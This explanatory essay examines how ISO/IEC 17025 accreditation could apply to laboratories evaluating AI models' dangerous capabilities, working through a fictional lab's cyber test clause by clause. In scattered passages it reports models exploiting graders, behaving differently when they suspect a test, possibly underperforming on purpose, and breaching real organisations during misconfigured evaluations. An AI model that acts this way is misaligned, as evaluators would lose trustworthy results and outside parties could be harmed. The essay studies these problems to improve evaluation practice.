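# Reproducibility and Traceability Requirements for Accredited Laboratories That Evaluate AI Models

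## Accredited laboratories and AI model evaluations: the background

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to perform specific tests. In fields as varied as food, construction and aerospace, accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An evaluation of an AI model is also a test, in which an evaluator gives the model questions or problems, records what it does and reports a score. When the evaluation concerns a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattack, the developer may rely on the score in deciding whether to release the model, and governments and the public may rely on it afterwards. They need some reason to think that another competent laboratory would have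 reached a similar score. Product laboratories have established ways of providing that reason, but evaluators of AI models are still developing theirs. A second laboratory often cannot get the questions used in an AI evaluation, and sometimes cannot get the model, a problem that product laboratories seldom face.

### How a test report comes to be trusted

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show a foreign buyer that its electric kettles do not overheat. As the client, the manufacturer orders a test from a laboratory and receives the report. The buyer has never heard of the laboratory and cannot repeat the test, but can follow a chain of recognition from the report back to an international standard.

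ISO/IEC 17025 began as a guide that ISO first released in 1978. It became a full standard in 1999 and reached its current edition in 2017, according to LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*. Its general requirements cover how a laboratory chooses and checks its methods, keeps records and reports results. Other documents set out the methods for testing particular products, such as kettles. ANAB notes in *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation* that the standard applies to organisations of any size that do laboratory work, so a non-profit with a dozen staff could in principle apply for accreditation.

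Accreditation bodies such as ANAB assess laboratories and grant, limit or withdraw accreditation. ANAB reviews a laboratory's documents, carries out an assessment, has the laboratory correct any faults and then decides on accreditation. NATA explains in *Demystifying Accreditation and Certification* that Australian assessors examine test methods, staff competence, equipment calibration and data integrity as well as the paperwork.

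In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a similar programme. According to NIST, a laboratory that passes receives a certificate and a "scope of accreditation" listing the test methods it covers. The accreditation lasts one year. Where a suitable scheme exists, the laboratory must also pass proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar objects and an organiser judges each laboratory against criteria set in advance.

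Accreditation applies only to the tests within its scope, so a careful reader of a test report checks the scope before the certificate. If a laboratory is accredited to measure lead in drinking water but not to test kettles, its kettle results have no accredited standing, however good they are. Likewise, accreditation to test AI models with multiple-choice chemistry questions would not cover a test in which a model attacks a computer network.

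Accreditation bodies also check one another. A team of peers, whom ILAC (the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation) describes as generally senior staff of experienced accreditation bodies, visits each applicant body and assesses it against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Bodies that pass join a mutual recognition arrangement and, according to ILAC's *Accredited Conformity Assessment Bodies*, accept the results of each other's accredited laboratories. A test report issued in one country can therefore be accepted in another.

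ILAC no longer runs the arrangement. In *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), Global ACI informed regulators that it had replaced ILAC and the parallel forum for certification on 1 January 2026, and that existing recognition continued unbroken. It also offered them a model clause requiring results to come from bodies that hold accreditation from a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator of AI could already adopt the clause, but it would have little effect until accreditation bodies had worked out what a scope for dangerous-capability evaluations should contain.

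Accreditation is easily confused with certification. The Swiss government's SME portal, in *Accreditation and certification*, defines certification as a third party's written confirmation that a product, process, system or person meets requirements, whereas accreditation recognises the competence of the organisation that does the checking. Certifiers can also be accredited, but under different standards from laboratories. Cofrac, in *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, lists ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems. A laboratory may also have its own management system certified under ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, but ILAC (2018) warned clients that this certificate does not by itself show that the laboratory's tests are accurate and reliable.

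An accredited laboratory that reports a model's success rate on cyber tasks has not declared the model safe, because someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) that several US laws and bills provide for would both test models and judge the results. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want an IVO to conduct or supervise tests and also to determine whether the AI system meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC 17025 fits the testing, but the determination probably belongs under a different standard, perhaps ISO/IEC 17029, which Cofrac lists for validation and verification.

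### The parts of an AI evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a model can break into badly configured web servers. (The figures here are invented.) The laboratory builds 40 small servers, each with a known flaw and a file containing a secret string of characters. Each server is one task. The model under test is a particular version with particular settings, including how much reasoning it may do before it answers and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. The company that hosts the model also belongs in the description. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), cautions that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

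A model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to attack a server. In this example, the harness presents the task, passes the model's commands to the server, returns the server's output, stops the attempt after 100 commands and records everything in a transcript. The laboratory also has to find out what the model can do at its best, which is called elicitation. It tries different instructions, more reasoning and a higher command limit. It should do this on servers other than the 40. The International Network counts tuning on the data that produce the final result among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

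The grader here is a short program that compares the string the model submits with the string in the file. Many evaluations have no answer that a program can check, so a second language model grades the response against a written rubric. The International Network wants evaluators to validate such a grader against human judgements on a sample.

The laboratory's last step is to calculate the score. The model makes five attempts at each of the 40 tasks and succeeds in 84 of the 200 attempts, so the laboratory can report 42%. But the model has solved 26 of the 40 tasks at least once, so the laboratory can also report 65%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliably the model breaks in, while the second measures how many of these servers it can break into given several tries. If the report omits the rule for combining attempts, the reader cannot tell which capability the laboratory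 measured.

Developers run evaluations of this kind on their own models, and so do government institutes, non-profits and a few companies from outside. The government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The International Network, founded in November 2024, joins institutes and agencies from nine countries and the European Union. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* names the non-profits METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Palisade Research, as well as the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has hired to evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes legislation on IVOs, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

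Independent evaluators often work in a hurry. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it received four. Four days leave little time to repeat tests, and according to AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20.

### Repeatable, reproducible, traceable

Measurement scientists classify agreement between measurements by which conditions change from one to the next. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* gives the standard definitions. Under repeatability conditions, the same people use the same procedure and equipment in the same place within a short time. Under intermediate precision conditions, the procedure and place stay the same over a longer period, but the operators or calibration may change. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and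 measuring systems differ.

In the server example, running the 200 attempts twice in an afternoon tests repeatability, and sending the whole method to a second laboratory tests reproducibility. The middle case is harder for AI models than for kettles. A kettle left in a cupboard for a month stays the same, but in that time a provider can change the configuration of a model that the laboratory reaches over the internet, and the laboratory may be unable to tell.

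Even metrologists use "reproducibility" somewhat loosely. In its definition, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, allows different measuring systems to use different procedures, and advises people to specify, as far as is practical, which conditions they changed. Comparisons between laboratories usually use a narrower sense, in which every laboratory applies the same method to the same object. This isolates the laboratory as a source of disagreement, which is what an accreditation body wants to know about.

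"Traceability" has two senses. In the JCGM vocabulary, a result has *metrological traceability* if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a stated reference. Every calibration along the way adds some uncertainty. For example, a laboratory's thermometer may have been calibrated against a better thermometer, which was calibrated against an instrument at a national institute. People also use "traceability" for the history of a sample, document or instrument, so the JCGM recommends the full term wherever the two senses might be confused.

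When AI evaluators call a result traceable, they nearly always mean that its history can be traced. A better term for this is an evidence trail, meaning the records that connect a reported score to the model version, tasks, settings, transcripts and grading decisions behind it. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of both the model under test and any model that acts as grader, along with the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings. A laboratory could do all this flawlessly and still have no common reference for comparing its score of 42% with another laboratory's 42% on a different set of servers.

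The two professions also use the term "test item" differently. In ISO/IEC 17025, which has a clause on handling "test or calibration items", a test item is the object that the client wants tested. In the International Network's glossary, it is an individual question or problem. A contract that requires a laboratory to return all test items after the work could therefore refer to the model or to the questions, and the difference is important if the questions concern nerve agents. Calling the model the "model under test" and each question or problem a "task" avoids the ambiguity.

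### Four levels of reproduction

Someone who claims to have reproduced an AI result may have done any of four exercises. These differ in how much the second laboratory does from scratch, and therefore in which mistakes they can expose.

The least demanding way to reproduce an evaluation is to re-score the stored transcripts. The second laboratory grades what the model did again, without rerunning anything. This catches arithmetic errors and graders that reject a correct string because of a stray space. It also catches undeserved successes. CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its own agent evaluations, and NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports several cases in which a model had come across the solution or exploited the grader. The scores alone would not have shown this. Re-scoring cannot show whether the model would do the same if the evaluation were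 run again.

For that, the second laboratory has to re-run the same code on the same tasks and model. A large gap between the two scores may mean that the first score was high by chance, that someone recorded a setting wrongly or that the two laboratories received different versions of the model. Some gap is normal because language models choose their words partly at random. The International Network points out that outputs vary even when evaluators turn this randomness down to zero, because of the way providers process requests in batches. But re-running the code also repeats every bug in it. If the harness cuts off the server's output too early, the model will miss the same clues in both laboratories, and the two will agree on a score that is too low.

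Re-implementing the method independently removes this weakness. The second laboratory keeps the tasks but writes its own harness and grader from the written description, which tends to show where the description was incomplete. If the two laboratories' scores agree, that is good evidence that the score does not depend on a quirk of one piece of software. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the first harness may have had a bug or the second laboratory may be worse at elicitation.

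The most demanding exercise is to test the same capability with new tasks. In the example, the second laboratory builds its own 40 servers. The score will probably fall if the model saw the original servers in training, or if the first laboratory chose servers that nearly all had the same kind of flaw. But it may also fall because the new servers are harder, so a drop from 42% to 30% does not show that anyone made an error. The second laboratory needs an independent measure of difficulty before it can conclude more from the drop.

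One kind of error can persist despite all four. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that notice they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. If a model does this in every laboratory, the results will be reproducible but invalid, because they will all be wrong about how the model acts in ordinary use.

### Why tasks and models stay secret

Evaluators withhold tasks partly to prevent leakage. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes a task set, a later model may score well from memory. The International Network notes that keeping the questions or the answers private reduces this risk. NIST does this in a programme that evaluates models on unseen data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

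The second reason is that test materials can be hazardous, since the answer key to a good test of weapons knowledge contains weapons knowledge. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prompts, elicitation procedures and harnesses around the tasks may also be sensitive. Its example of material too dangerous even for confidential review is a working harness for measuring how much a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

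Developers withhold copies of their models partly because the models are trade secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details of how developers build and protect their systems are legitimately confidential, and they list model theft among the risks that auditors should examine. A thief who obtains the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each laboratory that holds a copy adds to the risk of theft. A developer therefore has good reason to offer laboratories remote access that it can cut off, instead of a copy.

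A dangerous-capability evaluation is most useful before release, when the developer can still change its plans, but the version tested then may never reach the public. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding on one version needs to be reviewed again when an updated version is deployed. A second laboratory that starts work after the launch may be testing a different version.

Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms, and they see no reason why AI should be different. The precedent is sound for the laboratory that first evaluates a model, but weaker for a second laboratory that reproduces the evaluation. The developer must then share everything again, perhaps with an organisation it did not choose, only to check a result it was content with.

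Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the more consequential a claim is, the less reproducible it is. They rate reproducibility as high for ordinary image-recognition results and near zero for a developer's conclusions about systemic risk. These ratings are their own judgement, but they cite a telling example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations, yet key passages of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

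How a second laboratory can reproduce an evaluation depends on which materials are kept secret. If it has the model but not the tasks, it can build new tasks of its own. If it has the transcripts but not the model, it can re-score them, provided it is allowed to see the tasks and answers they contain. It needs both the model and the tasks to re-run or re-implement the original test.

All this became pressing in 2026. That year, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit independent evaluators to their premises, and Illinois passed a law that will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. More decisions will soon depend on outside evaluators' reports. Yet in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI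 evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

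## What ISO/IEC 17025 requires, clause by clause, and what it would mean for an AI evaluation

ISO/IEC 17025 could apply to AI evaluation without changes because its requirements are general. But an assessor would first have to work out what each clause means in a laboratory whose instruments are software and whose sample is a model on someone else's computers.

The laboratory with the 40 badly configured web servers, here called Fenwick, is fictional, as are its figures. It has nine staff, and a developer has paid it to test a model before release. It applies for accreditation with a scope limited to measuring how often a language model with command-line access breaks into a server from Fenwick's own task set within 100 commands. Under clause 5.3, Fenwick could claim conformity only for that activity, excluding any part that another company does on a permanent basis.

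The assessor will want to see real work as well as manuals. Assessors from the International Accreditation Service (IAS) follow its *Assessment Checklist for 17025* (2025), choosing a finished job and tracing it from the report back to the technical records, the contract, the method and the sample. Assessors from PJLA, another accreditation body, use its *LF-56 17025:2017 Working Document* (2025) to record the documents, observed practices and interviews behind each finding.

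The middle column of the table below summarizes the standard's requirements, as given in IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), which follows the standard's wording. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the clauses contain nothing specific to AI.

| Clause | What an assessor looks for in an ordinary laboratory | Counterpart in an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
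| 4.1 Impartiality | A current list of relationships and payments that could bias results, with a remedy for each | The same list, including income from developers, free use of their models and shares that staff own |
| 4.2 Confidentiality | Enforceable undertakings that protect the client's information | Undertakings that cover unreleased models, and a contract term on what the laboratory may publish |
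| 6.2 Personnel | Written skill requirements for each job, and proof that staff meet them | Named people with skill in elicitation, statistics and the subject of the test |
| 6.3 Facilities | Control and records of temperature, dust, vibration or anything else that could spoil a result | Network isolation, adequate computing capacity and restricted access to hazardous tasks |
| 6.4 Equipment | Instruments with known versions, working order and regular checks | The same for the harness, graders and task servers |
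| 7.2 Methods | Proof that staff can perform a standard method, or a validation of the laboratory's own | Validation of nearly every method, since few standard ones exist |
| 7.4 Handling of the object tested | Samples with unique labels, in storage that keeps them unchanged | The exact model version, provider and settings, and checks for changes during the test |
| 7.5 Technical records | Original readings, written down at the time, that would allow a repeat of the test | Full transcripts, code versions, settings and grading decisions |
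| 7.7 Validity of results | Control samples, repeat tests and comparisons with other laboratories | A frozen control model, repeat runs and exchanges with other evaluators |
| 7.8 Reports | Method, object, dates, results and deviations, with the client's own data marked as such | The score with its scoring rule and budget, and a mark on facts that only the developer can confirm |
| 7.11 Control of data | Software that the laboratory tested before use, and protection against tampering | Tested scoring code and log storage, with a record of every change |

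### Independence, confidentiality and skill

Clause 4.1 allows a laboratory to take money from the company whose product it tests, but the laboratory must keep looking for relationships that could bias its results and be able to show how it removes or reduces each risk. IECEx lists ownership, finances, shared resources and contracts among the possible sources of such risks. Fenwick might disclose that one developer provides 60% of its income, and show that its fee does not depend on the score and that the person who authorises reports has no part in sales. An assessor could check this in an afternoon. The developer's power to refuse Fenwick access next time is harder to deal with. Fenwick can list that risk, but it can do little about it without other clients or a regulator that assigns laboratories to developers.

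Developers also influence methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company gives outside evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' best performance. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness. This makes technical sense, because a bare interface can hide what a model can do with proper tools, but it also gives the company a say in how its own models are tested. Clause 7.1 allows a client to specify a method, as long as the laboratory warns the client when the method is unsuitable and the client's requests do not compromise the results. Fenwick could accept Codex, run a second harness of its own choosing and record why it used both.

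Clause 4.2, on confidentiality, allows an accredited laboratory to keep its results from the public. The laboratory must tell the client in advance what it intends to publish. It must treat everything else it learns from the work as the client's property, unless the client has published it or agreed to its release. If Fenwick were accredited, it could therefore find that a model breaks into servers 42% of the time and tell only the developer. The public or a regulator would see the result only if a contract or a law provided for it. The clause also protects informants. If an employee of the developer told Fenwick that the version it received was not the one due for release, Fenwick could not reveal the source to the developer without that person's consent.

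Hazardous tasks need a different kind of secrecy because disclosing them would endanger the public as well as the client. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold chemical, biological or cyber datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. Clause 7.11 requires laboratories to protect records from unauthorised access, but ISO/IEC 17025 does not grade information by the harm it could do, so an accreditation body would have to add such a scale.

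Product laboratories have already faced a staff competence problem similar to that of AI evaluators. A2LA, an American accreditation body, observed in July 2026 that people in highly automated laboratories often learn to run the software without learning the equipment behind it. A technician who tests radios may click "run" without understanding the spectrum analyser's settings or noticing that a signal has overloaded it. In A2LA's view, the laboratory must have an expert, though it need not be the operator.

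Clause 6.2 requires staff who can judge the significance of a deviation. At Fenwick, a junior engineer can start all 200 attempts with one command, but someone has to notice that the model refused to attack in 30 of them and understand how that affects the score. With 84 successes, Fenwick would report 42% if it counts the refusals as failures and 49% if it leaves them out. To check this competence, an assessor might show an engineer a transcript with a fault in it and ask what went wrong.

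### Containment as a facility requirement

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Cyber tests are prone to this kind of accident because the evaluator asks a model to attack a target and gives it the tools. If a wrong setting leaves a route to the internet, the model may attack a system outside the test. An accreditation body would miss the most dangerous part of Fenwick's work if it examined only the statistics and record-keeping.

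An assessor checking containment could start with clause 6.3, although its purpose is to protect the validity of results rather than outside systems. It requires that facilities not harm that validity. The laboratory must document the conditions it needs, monitor them, control access, prevent contamination and keep incompatible activities apart. Some of these measures could also help with containment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends disabling internet access where a task does not need it, because models may otherwise look up the answers. The same step would keep an attacking model away from other people's servers. But if a model attacked an outside company and also solved its task fairly, the score would still be valid, and Fenwick might not have breached clause 6.3. Accreditation bodies would therefore need a separate containment requirement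 for such scopes, just as ISO/IEC 23532 supplements the general standard for IT security laboratories.

Fenwick cannot disconnect all its equipment from outside networks, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the harness must connect to them. The task servers need no outside connection. An assessor could ask an engineer to try to reach an outside address from a task server. The attempt should fail, and the log should show it. The assessor would also want to know who can change the network rules, who can stop a run and how long stopping it takes. One successful check would prove little, because a changed setting could open a connection the next day. Dated records showing that Fenwick repeats the check before every job would be better evidence.

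If Fenwick works on the developer's premises or cloud account, clause 6.3.5 still makes it responsible for the conditions there. Fenwick would have to repeat the containment check there, or decline the work if the developer refused to allow it.

Clause 7.10 also requires a procedure for work that goes wrong. The laboratory decides whether to halt, examines the effect on earlier results, informs the client where necessary and names who may authorise a restart. It need not inform anyone else, so a containment rule for AI laboratories should probably add a duty to warn any organisation that the model attacked.

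### Software as the measuring instrument

Clause 6.4 counts software and reference data as equipment, so Fenwick's harness, grader and task servers all need version numbers and evidence that they work. Fenwick also uses a language model hosted by another company to search transcripts for cheating. Clause 6.4.2 applies the same requirements to equipment outside a laboratory's permanent control, but the provider could update this model without telling Fenwick.

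Fenwick could keep 100 transcripts that its staff have labelled by hand and run the scanner on them before each job. The International Network already recommends validating such scanners against human labels, and the intermediate checks in clause 6.4.10 would make this routine. If the scanner failed a check, clause 6.4.9 would require Fenwick to stop using it and examine the effect of the fault. Fenwick would then have to revisit every job since the last successful check, so frequent checks would leave fewer reports in doubt.

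Software can also run without error while calculating the wrong quantity. A2LA gives an example from plastics testing, where ASTM D638 and ISO 527 require different measures of stiffness, the secant modulus and the chord modulus. A machine set up for the ASTM method will produce a precise figure that does not meet the ISO method. AI evaluators can make the same mistake by using the wrong rule for combining attempts. On Fenwick's servers, the result was 42% or 65% depending on the rule. An assessor could score a few servers by hand to check that the program calculates what the written method specifies.

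Clause 7.11 requires Fenwick to validate the systems that collect and process its data before using them, and to authorise, document and validate every change. Under a note to the clause, commercial off-the-shelf software in general use can count as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. Many evaluation frameworks, such as Inspect, are free and open-source, and accreditation bodies would have to decide whether the note covers them. Fenwick would have to validate its own modifications either way.

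### A sample that the laboratory never holds

At an ordinary laboratory, IAS assessors visit the place where staff receive, store and dispose of samples. Fenwick has no such place because it receives an internet address, an access key and the name of a model. Clause 7.4 requires unambiguous identification, and one product name can cover several versions, so Fenwick needs the developer's internal identifier for the version and a written statement of which safeguards are active.

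The laboratory must also protect the item it tests from change, but it cannot put a seal on a remote model. The laboratory could send the same 20 short prompts at the start, middle and end of the job and compare the answers. Since answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, this would reveal a replaced model more reliably than a small adjustment. The International Network warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with a shorter context or with its numbers compressed to save memory. It suggests comparing early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations. This is a useful check on a public model, but the only figures available for an unreleased one may come from the client.

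If the developer replaces the model halfway through the test, Fenwick can apply the rule for samples that arrive in the wrong condition. The laboratory consults the client and records the answer. If the client wants the test to continue, the report must include a disclaimer identifying which results the change may have affected. Product laboratories can also put a doubtful sample back in storage and retest it later, but Fenwick can't retest the model after its access ends.

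### Records from which another team could repeat the test

Clause 7.5 is the core of the standard's approach to reproducibility. It requires technical records to contain enough information to repeat the work under conditions "as close as possible to the original". Records must include dates and the names of the people who did the work and checked it. Staff must record observations when they make them, and corrections must leave the original entry visible. IAS has its assessors choose one job and judge whether its records would be sufficient to repeat it.

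For Fenwick's test, a second team that had never spoken to the staff would need:

- the model's exact identifier, the provider, the dates of the test and the state of the safeguards;
- stored copies of the 40 servers, with the flaw and the secret string in each;
- the harness code at the revision used, and the versions of the other software it depends on;
- every instruction to the model, its reasoning and randomness settings, and the limits on commands, tokens and time;
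- the settings that Fenwick tried and rejected during elicitation, its reasons, and the separate servers on which it tried them;
- all 200 transcripts, including errors, interruptions and restarts;
- the grader's code and its decision on each attempt, with the name, date and reason wherever a person overruled it;
- the rule that turns 200 decisions into one score.

A hurried team could easily neglect some of these. If Fenwick keeps only the instructions for building its servers, a team that follows them a year later may download newer software in which the maker has fixed the flaw, and the model will then fail a task that has become impossible. The list includes stored copies to prevent this. Interruptions can instead inflate the score. If the provider's system fails during 12 attempts and Fenwick restarts only those in which the model had not yet succeeded, the model gets extra chances that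 the final score will not show.

A second laboratory needs to know the rejected settings because they show how much work went into elicitation. If Fenwick tried 60 versions of its instructions and the second laboratory tries only two, its lower score is weak evidence about the model.

An assessor can confirm that the records are sufficient to repeat the evaluation, but the standard gives no other laboratory a right to see them. Clause 7.5 requires Fenwick to keep the records, and clause 4.2 requires it to keep the client's information confidential. Clause 8.4 ties the retention period to the laboratory's contractual obligations, so a developer and a laboratory could agree on a short period. A regulator that wants to be able to have an evaluation repeated would itself have to set a minimum retention period and establish a right of access.

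### Checks between jobs, and the final report

Clause 7.7 covers how a laboratory detects drift in its whole system. Fenwick could run a frozen copy of an older model with public weights on the 40 servers every month. If the score dropped from about 20% to 5%, Fenwick would suspect its own harness or servers, because the model had not changed. It could also borrow the laboratory practice of blind samples and slip in a few servers with no known flaw. A "success" on one of these would point to a faulty grader, a leaked answer or a flaw that Fenwick had overlooked.

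The clause also requires the laboratory to record such results in a way that makes trends detectable. A2LA points to radio test systems that correct for signal loss automatically and leave no data that would show a trend. A harness that retries failed model calls without recording them has the same weakness, because a connection could fail more often every week without anyone noticing. Clause 7.7.2 adds comparisons with other laboratories, including proficiency testing, but only where these are available and appropriate. Fenwick may be able to reply that nobody offers a suitable scheme, and the assessor would have to accept that.

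The report must identify the method, the object, the dates and any deviations, and state that the results relate only to the object tested, which for Fenwick is one version of one model. Clause 7.8.2.2, which would improve many AI evaluation reports, requires the laboratory to mark information that the client supplied and to add a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the results. Fenwick would have to make clear in its report that it has only the developer's word that the safeguards were off, that the version was the one due for release and that the training data did not include similar tasks.

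Clause 7.8 also separates results, such as a score of 42%, from interpretations, such as a statement that the model would help an unskilled criminal. Only authorised staff may release an interpretation, and the laboratory must document the basis for it. If the developer wants to know whether the model stays below a limit of 50%, the laboratory and the developer must agree on the decision rule beforehand, including what happens when the uncertainty range (clause 7.6) includes the limit.

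### Can a competent laboratory measure danger?

A laboratory only has to verify that it can perform a standard method, but it has to validate methods that it developed itself, modified or applied outside their intended scope. Which requirement applies therefore depends largely on what counts as a standard method, the subject of European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods*.

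Fenwick built its own test, so it needs a full validation. Evaluators who start from public task sets may need one too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, mentions that when OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed a published test of biology protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That seems sensible, but an accredited laboratory would have had to validate the new version.

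Clause 7.2.2 suggests several techniques, including varying the conditions to see how much the result changes. A biologist might change an incubator's temperature, and Fenwick would change the command limit and the wording of its instructions. The limit could matter a great deal. OpenAI cites cyber tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Fenwick's 42% may therefore depend as much on the limit of 100 commands as on the model.

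Validation must also show that the test responds to the right thing, which laboratories call selectivity. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had earned some of its successes by exploiting the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Fenwick would have to show that it can catch such shortcuts, and that its servers are neither so easy nor so hard that all models get similar scores.

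A critic could object that accreditation shows only that a laboratory followed its method, not that the method measures danger. Even if Fenwick ran all 200 attempts without error and the model failed every one, the model might still help criminals break into hospitals.

The validation clause partly answers this. Validation must be as extensive as the application requires, and its records must include a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. INAB, the Irish accreditation body, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a method meets the requirements for a specific intended use. OLAS, Luxembourg's accreditation body, grants accreditation only if the laboratory has completed validation by the time of the audit. So an assessor can ask whether the test measures what the laboratory claims, and can refuse accreditation if the evidence is poor.

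But the laboratory writes its own statement of intended use. Fenwick can thoroughly validate a claim to measure how often a model breaks into these 40 servers within 100 commands, although readers can infer almost nothing about hospitals from that claim. To claim that its test shows whether a model gives criminals a dangerous advantage, Fenwick needs evidence about criminals, about defenders and about how well success on its servers predicts success elsewhere. It has no reference model of known danger to check its result against.

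Some clients may not need the broader claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among leading developers, lists building confidence in safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing expertise as possible purposes. A developer that mainly wants extra expertise can use a narrow result, but a government that wants to know whether a release is safe needs the broader claim and should read the intended use before the score.

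The reply based on clause 7.2 also works better for high scores than for low ones. If a model breaks into 26 of the 40 servers and the transcripts show no cheating, it can break into servers of that kind. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, refusals or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI recommends calling a result a lower bound if performance is still improving when evaluators have pushed elicitation as far as they can.

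Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if led to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. However, OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment evaluation, compared with none of the comparison samples. It is unclear how the model would have behaved without that suspicion. Validation can support a claim that a model can do at least a certain amount long before it can support a claim that the model can do no more. A developer deciding on a release usually wants to make the second claim.

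### Flexible scope for methods that change

Evaluation methods can become outdated within months, because new models may solve every task in a set or need a harness that did not exist when the assessor last visited. Under a fixed scope, the laboratory is accredited for particular methods and must apply for an extension to add another. For an extension too, OLAS requires the laboratory to have completed validation by the time of the audit. A laboratory with only a few days to test an unreleased model could not wait for that audit.

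In other fields, accreditation bodies handle this with flexible scope. The body assesses the laboratory's competence in a family of methods and its procedure for changing and validating them. The laboratory may then change or add methods within that family without a new assessment, as long as it keeps an up-to-date list of them. The assessor reviews the changes at the next visit. The standard allows this. Clause 5.3 requires the laboratory to define its range of activities, and clause 7.2.2.2 requires it to determine the effect of each change and revalidate the method if the change undermines the original validation.

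Fenwick's flexible scope might cover tests in which a language model attacks isolated computer systems and a program checks for a secret string. The International Network recommends numbering versions of an evaluation so that readers can tell a bug fix from an addition or a significant redesign, and Fenwick could set requirements for each kind of change. After a bug fix, it would run the frozen control model and look for an unexpected score. If it added ten servers, it would also check their difficulty. If it replaced the 100-command limit with a much larger token budget, it would validate the method again and warn readers not to compare new scores with old ones. A test of knowledge about nerve agents would fall outside the scope, even if Fenwick used the same software.

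METR has already done something similar without accreditation. According to OpenAI, when METR enlarged its task set and switched software frameworks, it published the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. This keeps scores comparable, but it requires continued access to the older models, which a small laboratory may not have.

Flexible scope also leaves more to the laboratory's own judgement. If Fenwick changed its method every three months and an assessor came once a year, about four versions would come into use between visits. If the assessor then found that one of them had been poorly validated, Fenwick could recall the reports that relied on it, but the developer might have released the model months earlier. For dangerous-capability evaluations, an accreditation body could reasonably demand notice of every major redesign and examine some of them immediately.

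### What existing AI documents would fill

Evaluators could use existing guidance to interpret some of these clauses. NIST's draft AI 800-2, opened for comment in January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. These correspond fairly well to clauses 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8. A comment from Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. That would bring the draft closer to ISO/IEC 17025, which lists repeatability and reproducibility among the characteristics a laboratory may assess when validating a method. NIST covers uncertainty in a separate document, AI 800-3.

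The International Network's July 2026 guidance is the most useful of these documents for clause 7.5 because it specifies which logs, settings and code versions to keep. It covers existing automated evaluations. It excludes red-team tests, studies of how much a model helps people, and the construction of new evaluations. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although the International Network considers many of its practices applicable to them. Fenwick's test is out of scope both because it is agentic and because Fenwick built it.

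Some of the advice would also be expensive to follow. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and reserving 20–30% for the final result. Fenwick would then have to build between 133 and 200 servers to report on 40. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. An accreditation body would have to settle that, since its assessors must decide whether a laboratory meets each clause.

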